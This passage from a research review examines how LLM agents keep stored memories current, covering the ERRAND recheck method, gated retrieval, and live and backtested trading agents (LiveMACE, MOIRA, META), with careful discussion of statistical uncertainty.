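Δ is the time since the last estimate, and κ is the sum of the rates at which the fact changes and changes back. If both rates are 1% a day, κ is 0.02 and q∞ is 50%. Thirty days after a check that confirmed the fact, q has risen to 23%.

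The value of a check is then

min{q · ℓ, (1 − q) · g}

where ℓ is the loss from using a wrong fact and g is the benefit given up by not using a right one. Suppose ℓ is $10 and g is $4. A check is worth $0.10 when q is 1%, $2.84 when q is 29%, and $0.20 when q is 95%. Checks are therefore most valuable for facts that are truly in doubt, because the agent can simply use a fact that is almost certainly right and ignore one that is almost certainly wrong.

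ERRAND multiplies this value by how often the agent uses the fact and how long the result of the check is likely to stay useful. The agent checks a fact only if the check's value per action exceeds a threshold, which rises when the budget for checks is tight. It also updates its estimates without a separate check whenever an ordinary task reveals whether a fact still holds.

Wu and colleagues tested this in a simulated world where paths closed and prices changed without notice. The agent started with 26 stored items. Without upkeep, the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded on 85.8% of the steps that relied on stored items when those items were still right, and on 6.3% when they had become wrong. The next table shows success on all the steps that upkeep could affect, including those where the agent did not use a stored item. Methods that made checks could use at most 12 actions per 100 steps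 to do so.

| Upkeep | 8B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 43.8% |
| Recheck on a fixed schedule | 61.4% | 46.7% |
| Recheck at any doubt | 61.9% | 48.5% |
| ERRAND | 71.9% | 50.6% |
| Remove wrong items, with perfect detection | 53.8% | 45.1% |

Removing wrong items helped much less than rechecking, even when detection was perfect, because the agent had nothing to replace them with. If the shop deleted its old refusals without recording the new limit, its assistant would still have to guess.

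With ERRAND, the 4B model did almost as well as the 8B model did without upkeep. The 8B model gained three times as many points from ERRAND as the 4B model, so in this test a larger model and better upkeep worked well together. The comparison of sizes is rough because the 4B run was an extra test of how the method works with a weak model.

More checking did not always improve results. With no limit on checking, ERRAND spent 11% of its steps on it. A method that rechecked at any doubt spent 71%, and did 4.5 points worse than ERRAND with its usual limit. In a second simulated world, a schedule that assumed typical lifetimes for facts succeeded 68.3% of the time when those assumptions held and 46.7% when they did not. ERRAND's success rate stayed between 66.5% and 69.7% as the rate of change varied tenfold. These results all come from scripted worlds, where checking a fact is easy once the agent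 reaches the right place.

### Limiting the influence of old examples

When no one can check old examples individually, a system can limit how much they affect its learning. Du, whose experiment on electricity and flight data showed that retrieval helped most when patterns recurred, also tested a version with three limits, or gates. The time gate excludes examples beyond a certain age. The similarity gate removes weak matches and gives closer ones more weight. The third gate limits the combined weight of the retrieved examples. The small network then learns from the combined error

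(ℓ_now + α · Σ w_j · ℓ_j) / (1 + α)

where ℓ_now is the error on the current example, ℓ_j is the error on a retrieved one, and the weights w_j reflect similarity. Because α is at most 1, the current example always has at least half of the total weight.

| Data | No retrieval | Retrieval without gates | Retrieval with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 68.6% | 73.9% | 72.6% |
| Electricity prices | 83.3% | 84.5% | 84.2% |
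| Flight delays | 71.2% | 71.0% | 71.2% |

The gates slightly reduced final accuracy on both electricity datasets, where retrieval was useful, and prevented a very small loss on the noisy flight data. They do not seem to have identified outdated examples. In a single run on electricity prices, 75% of the retrieved examples had the same label as the current example with the gates on, compared with 76% with them off. The gates use only age and similarity, and on day 45 an outdated refusal can still be fairly recent and a perfect match.

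Du's network also received the right answer after every prediction, so it could start learning a new rule immediately. The shop's assistant may get no correction until a customer complains.

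## Do trading agents with memory cope better when the market changes?

A trading agent learns within hours or days whether a decision made money, so it gets much faster feedback than the shop's assistant. In a month of live trading, memory reduced the worst losses of most models but raised returns for only two of five. Memory appeared to help more in tests on past prices, but those tests are short and noisy, and the models may have memorized some of the prices in training. This evidence doesn't show whether memory or model size matters more.

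### Why markets make a natural but noisy test

Market conditions change on their own, so a stored case can be useful in one month and harmful in the next. It is hard to measure how well an agent copes with these changes, because its return depends on luck, how much it invested and the general direction of prices, as well as on the quality of its decisions. Luck can play a large role, as shown by tests of FinMem, a trading agent that stores events and past results in layers of memory. In *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems*, Pei, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran FinMem five times on the same 13 cryptocurrencies over 1,037 days. It returned 320% on average, with a standard deviation of 108 percentage points between runs. An equal-weight portfolio of the coins returned 280%, so FinMem's lead could easily be due to chance.

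A model tested on past prices may also have learned the outcomes during training. Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Quantitative Trading*, treat such tests as weaker evidence than live trading. They cite FinLake-Bench, where agents' gains fell once the test period passed the models' knowledge cutoffs. Many studies also don't report basic precautions. Of the 80 trading studies that Xia, You and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Agentic Trading*, only 50 reported keeping training and test data in time order, and only 47 reported including trading costs.

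### A month of live trading

LiveMACE, the live test by Zhao and colleagues, ran from 13 April to 13 May 2026, so its five models could not have memorised the prices. Each model traded six cryptocurrencies and 17 US stocks through two accounts, one with memory and one without. Every account started with $10,000 in simulated money.

Agents started with an empty memory and could add short lessons, each consisting of a market condition, what followed it, and a rule for next time. A search ranked the lessons by similarity and age. To rank above a lesson from today, one from 30 days ago needed a similarity about 0.24 higher. The accounts without memory could still look up their own recent decisions, so the test measures what written lessons add to that record.

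| Model | Lessons stored | Return, without / with memory | Change in points | Largest fall from a peak, without / with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 12 | −2.07% / 0.84% | +2.91 | 4.31% / 1.01% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41 | −0.12% / 1.78% | +1.90 | 2.70% / 0.13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93 | 3.46% / 2.14% | −1.32 | 2.42% / 2.36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 3.45% / 1.99% | −1.46 | 1.41% / 1.51% |
| Qwen3-Max | 11 | 6.83% / 0.33% | −6.50 | 2.84% / 1.33% |

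On average, memory lowered returns by 0.9 points, but with only five pairs of accounts the 95% margin of error is about 4.6 points. If other pairs varied as much as these, reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 50 pairs.

The evidence on losses is more consistent. With memory, the largest fall from a peak shrank clearly for three of the five models, and the average loss in the worst 5% of periods shrank for all five. Part of this may be because the agents invested less. An agent that keeps half its money in cash roughly halves both its gains and its losses, and returns did move closer together, from a range of −2.1% to 6.8% without memory to a range of 0.3% to 2.1% with it.

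Qwen3-Max would have done better by investing less than by using memory. With memory, its largest fall shrank by about half and its return was 0.3%. Reducing every position by the same proportion, without memory, would have left a return of about 3.2%. Smaller positions alone could not have turned Grok's loss into a gain, so the trades in its two accounts must also have differed, either because of the lessons or by chance.

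Storing more lessons did not lead to better results. GPT-5.4 searched its memory 332 times but stored only one lesson, a warning against buying Bitcoin or Ether near a recent high. Gemini stored 93 lessons, but judge models gave it the lowest score for using what it retrieved.

Zhao and colleagues also looked at the period from 23 April, by which time the agents had spent ten days building up lessons. The comparison became more favourable to memory for four of the five models. For Qwen3-Max, though, the gap narrowed only because the later period was shorter. The account with memory fell behind slightly faster per day than before.

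### Caution when prices are flat and when they rise

Many of the lessons were to trade cautiously. On 7 and 8 May, DeepSeek retrieved a rule to wait for heavier trading before buying, and kept $9,330 in cash. The matching account without memory held Bitcoin, Solana and BNB and adjusted its positions for a rebound that did not happen. On 10 May, Grok followed lessons to keep its positions small and left about 80% of its money in cash. The matching account without memory spent more than half of its remaining cash on Bitcoin, whose price then stayed roughly flat and fell slightly two days later.

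Such caution can reduce gains, as it did for Qwen3-Max. Without memory, the model began buying more Solana on 8 May, after the price had risen about 10% in a week. Its account grew from $10,504 to $10,758 by 12 May. With memory, the model retrieved lessons to wait out a small loss and to consider selling after a strong rise. It stayed out of Solana, and its account grew only from $10,069 to $10,100.

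All three episodes took place within a week, so caution helped in Bitcoin and cost money in Solana at almost the same time. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the memory accumulated experience of controlling risk rather than maximising returns. This may be because agents see their losses more clearly than the gains they missed. The shop's case library could develop the same bias, because a wrongly granted refund appears in the accounts, but a customer who leaves after a wrong refusal may never appear in the tickets.

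### From stored cases to tested rules

An agent can learn from missed gains if the system records them. In *MOIRA*, Giannouris, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that trades pairs of stocks whose prices usually move together. Each day, the agent either stays out or bets on which stock will do better, buying that one and selling the other short (a bet that its price will fall). The system then records what each of the three choices would have earned.

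The agent keeps these records for only three days. Longer-lasting lessons have to pass a test. After trading through a training period of 27 days, the model proposes general rules that name no particular stock, and the system replays the same period with them. It keeps the new rules only if

total return with the new rules > total return with the old rules

The rules then stay fixed during the test. The shop could do something similar by drafting a refund guideline from old tickets and adopting it only if it would have led to better decisions on those tickets than the current one. A rule that passes this check can still fail after a change, because the check covers only the old period.

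The check may also be unreliable. In one run with Qwen3-32B, the system rejected a proposal that lowered the training return from 8.9% to 7.6%, then accepted the next one, which raised the return from 2.9% to 11.4%. The rejection should have left the old rules in place, yet their return apparently dropped from 8.9% to 2.9% between the two replays. If the return from the same rules can vary that much, one replay is weak evidence that a new rule is better.

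The agent's assumption that two stocks still move together is separate from its trading rules. The system tests this assumption by scoring six statistical warning signs and checking the news. Every 23 trading days, it replaces the pair if this evidence indicated at any point since the last review that the stocks had stopped moving together.

### Small and large models with the same memory

Giannouris and colleagues tested 11 models in 13 configurations over 75 trading days, from February to May 2025. The positions in the two stocks were either equal in size or hedged, meaning adjusted for how strongly one stock's price moves with the other's. The published tables show only the run with the median return out of three, so they don't show how much the runs differed.

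The table below compares model sizes by Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by its variability, scaled to a year. Each pair of figures lists the smaller model first.

| Models | Hedged positions | Equal positions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 1.53 / 2.20 | 0.54 / 0.29 |
| Qwen3, 4B and 32B, without extended reasoning | −0.60 / 1.31 | 0.58 / 1.56 |
| Qwen3, 4B and 32B, with extended reasoning | 0.33 / 2.36 | −0.17 / 2.07 |

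The larger model did better in five of the six comparisons. However, a Sharpe ratio measured over 75 days has a 95% margin of error of about 3.6 (1.96 × √(252/75)), which is larger than any difference in the table. The comparisons are probably more precise than that because the models traded in the same market, but all six cover the same weeks, so they are not independent. Among the commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 4.57 with hedged positions, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, which its developer intends for harder tasks, scored 1.17.

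All of these models used memory. The comparison therefore cannot show whether a small model with memory would match a large one without it.

MOIRA earned more than simple fixed bets in 10 or 11 of its 13 configurations, depending on how it sized positions, and in seven it earned more than a trading program that had learned from prices. These baselines used no data beyond prices, while MOIRA also used news and company descriptions, which may explain part of its lead. FinMem also had news but could not change the pair it traded. With GPT-4.1-mini and hedged positions, FinMem returned 15.6% and MOIRA 30.6%.

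### Removing the rules or the pair changes

Two further experiments switched off parts of MOIRA. GPT-4.1-mini used hedged positions and GPT-5.4-mini equal ones.

| Version | Return, GPT-4.1-mini | Return, GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 30.6% | 24.3% |
| Without tested rules | 23.4% | 2.7% |
| Without pair changes | 2.8% | 15.4% |

The agents without the tested rules still had their daily records and the reflections from one round of training, so the second row compares tested rules with untested lessons, not with an empty memory. Both models did better with the tested rules. The largest fall from a peak also shrank from 10.4% to 4.8% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 19.2% to 8.4% for GPT-5.4-mini.

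Changing pairs improved the GPT-4.1-mini agent's result by 27.8 points and the GPT-5.4-mini agent's by 8.9. But the GPT-4.1-mini agent changed its pair only twice during the test and the GPT-5.4-mini agent only three times, so one lucky choice could account for much of the benefit.

When an agent replaces an outdated belief, the cases it formed under that belief stay in its memory. On 21 April, an agent running on Qwen3-32B switched to a new pair and lost 1.8% and 2.3% on its first two bets on that pair. On 22 April, it still cited profitable bets on the old pair in its reasoning, which is a precedent mismatch. An agent running on Qwen3-4B lost 12.7% on 8 April, reversed its bet and lost another 5.6% the next day. It justified each bet by citing recent days when the same bet would have won.

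### A longer test and a new regime

In a longer test, the agents learned their rules from 28 days of trading and then used them without changes from January 2025 to March 2026. The GPT-4.1-mini agent returned 16.2% and the GPT-5.4-mini agent 25.4% over 303 days, while no baseline returned more than 2.6%.

The results of the 303-day test are encouraging, but much weaker than those of the 75-day test. GPT-4.1-mini's Sharpe ratio was 0.61, compared with 3.62 in the shorter test, and GPT-5.4-mini's was 0.83, compared with 2.79. The margin of error for the longer test is about 1.8, so neither ratio is clearly above zero. The two tests used different groups of stocks, which may explain some of the difference. The longer test also had no version without the rules or the pair changes, so it cannot show which of them helped.

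In the longer test, FinMem's results match those of a fixed bet on one stock against the other. FinMem apparently made that bet every day, so the test shows little about how its memory would affect its trading when the market changes.

To test a new regime, Giannouris and colleagues retrained the agents in June and July 2025 and tested them in a rising market from July to October. GPT-4.1-mini returned 8.39%, compared with 8.37% for the program that had learned from prices. GPT-5.4-mini returned 6.2%, compared with 4.5% for that program. Because the agents learned new rules first, this tests whether the method also works in another period, not whether old memory remains useful. In the shop, this would be like discarding the guideline after the June change and drafting another from July's tickets.

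Memorised prices could have helped GPT-5.4-mini in all of these tests. It came out in 2026, after the main test period, and the researchers replaced dates with step numbers but left company names visible. The Llama models came out in 2024, so they could not have memorised these prices. Among them, larger size helped with hedged positions but not with equal ones.

The returns also leave out trading costs. An agent that reversed its bet every day at a cost of 0.1% each time would lose about 7.5 percentage points over 75 days, more than GPT-5.4-mini's entire return in the new regime.

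### Retrieving individual past trades

*Agent Memory with Episodic Retrieval for Financial Decision-Making* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes META, a system that keeps individual cases instead of turning them into rules. For each trade, META stores the state of the market beforehand, the decision, the result and a written reflection. It retrieves up to five past trades with a similarity of at least 0.7, then predicts whether the price will rise or fall over the next four hours.

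The table shows the share of correct predictions. QuantAgent is a separate trading system without long-term memory.

| Asset | META without memory | META with memory | QuantAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil futures | 52.5% | 56.0% | 57.7% |
| S&P 500 futures | 50.0% | 64.0% | 55.0% |
| Nasdaq-100 futures | 40.0% | 62.0% | 53.3% |
| QQQ, a Nasdaq-100 fund | 55.0% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| Bitcoin | 48.0% | 56.0% | 50.7% |

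Memory raised META's accuracy by 10.8 points on average. But META without memory did worse than QuantAgent on all five assets, so part of the gain made up for a weak starting point. With memory, META was 4.6 points ahead of QuantAgent on average.

The results also look noisy. The Nasdaq-100 futures and the QQQ fund follow the same index, yet memory added 22 points for one and 6.5 for the other. Their different trading hours seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. The test covered the last 300 four-hour periods for each asset, which is 50 days for Bitcoin. If each period supplied one prediction, the difference between two accuracies would have a margin of error of about 8 points. In a separate comparison of search methods, META with memory got only 52% right on crude oil, slightly less than without memory.

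In one example, close matches gave little indication of what would happen next. While Bitcoin's price was falling, META retrieved five past trades with similarities between 0.81 and 0.89. Four were bets on a further fall, and only two of those made money. META again bet on a further fall. When results are this mixed, an agent prone to experience following may copy the most common decision without good evidence that it works.

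Xu and colleagues also compared META's accuracy in rising, falling, steady and suddenly changing markets. It differed by only 4 to 6 points, which they present as a sign of robustness. They did not report how META without memory did in each kind of market, so we don't know how much memory improved robustness, if at all.

### Memory compared with size

None of these three experiments varies memory and model size together. LiveMACE switches memory on and off, but its models come from five developers and differ in much more than size. MOIRA compares sizes only with memory on, and its ablations use two other models. The META experiment tests memory without comparing model sizes.

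MOIRA still allows a rough comparison between the effects of tested rules and model size. Removing the rules lowered the Sharpe ratio by 1.1 for GPT-4.1-mini and 2.4 for GPT-5.4-mini. Moving from a small open model to a large one changed the ratio by −0.3 to +2.2. The two effects are similar in size and come from different models over the same 75 days, so there is little reason to prefer one approach over the other.

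Hua and colleagues cite a live test, Agent Market Arena, in which an agent's design explained more of the variation in performance than the choice of language model. This suggests a trader should not rely on a better model alone. But design includes how an agent gathers information, controls risk and reaches decisions, so the finding does not isolate the effect of memory.
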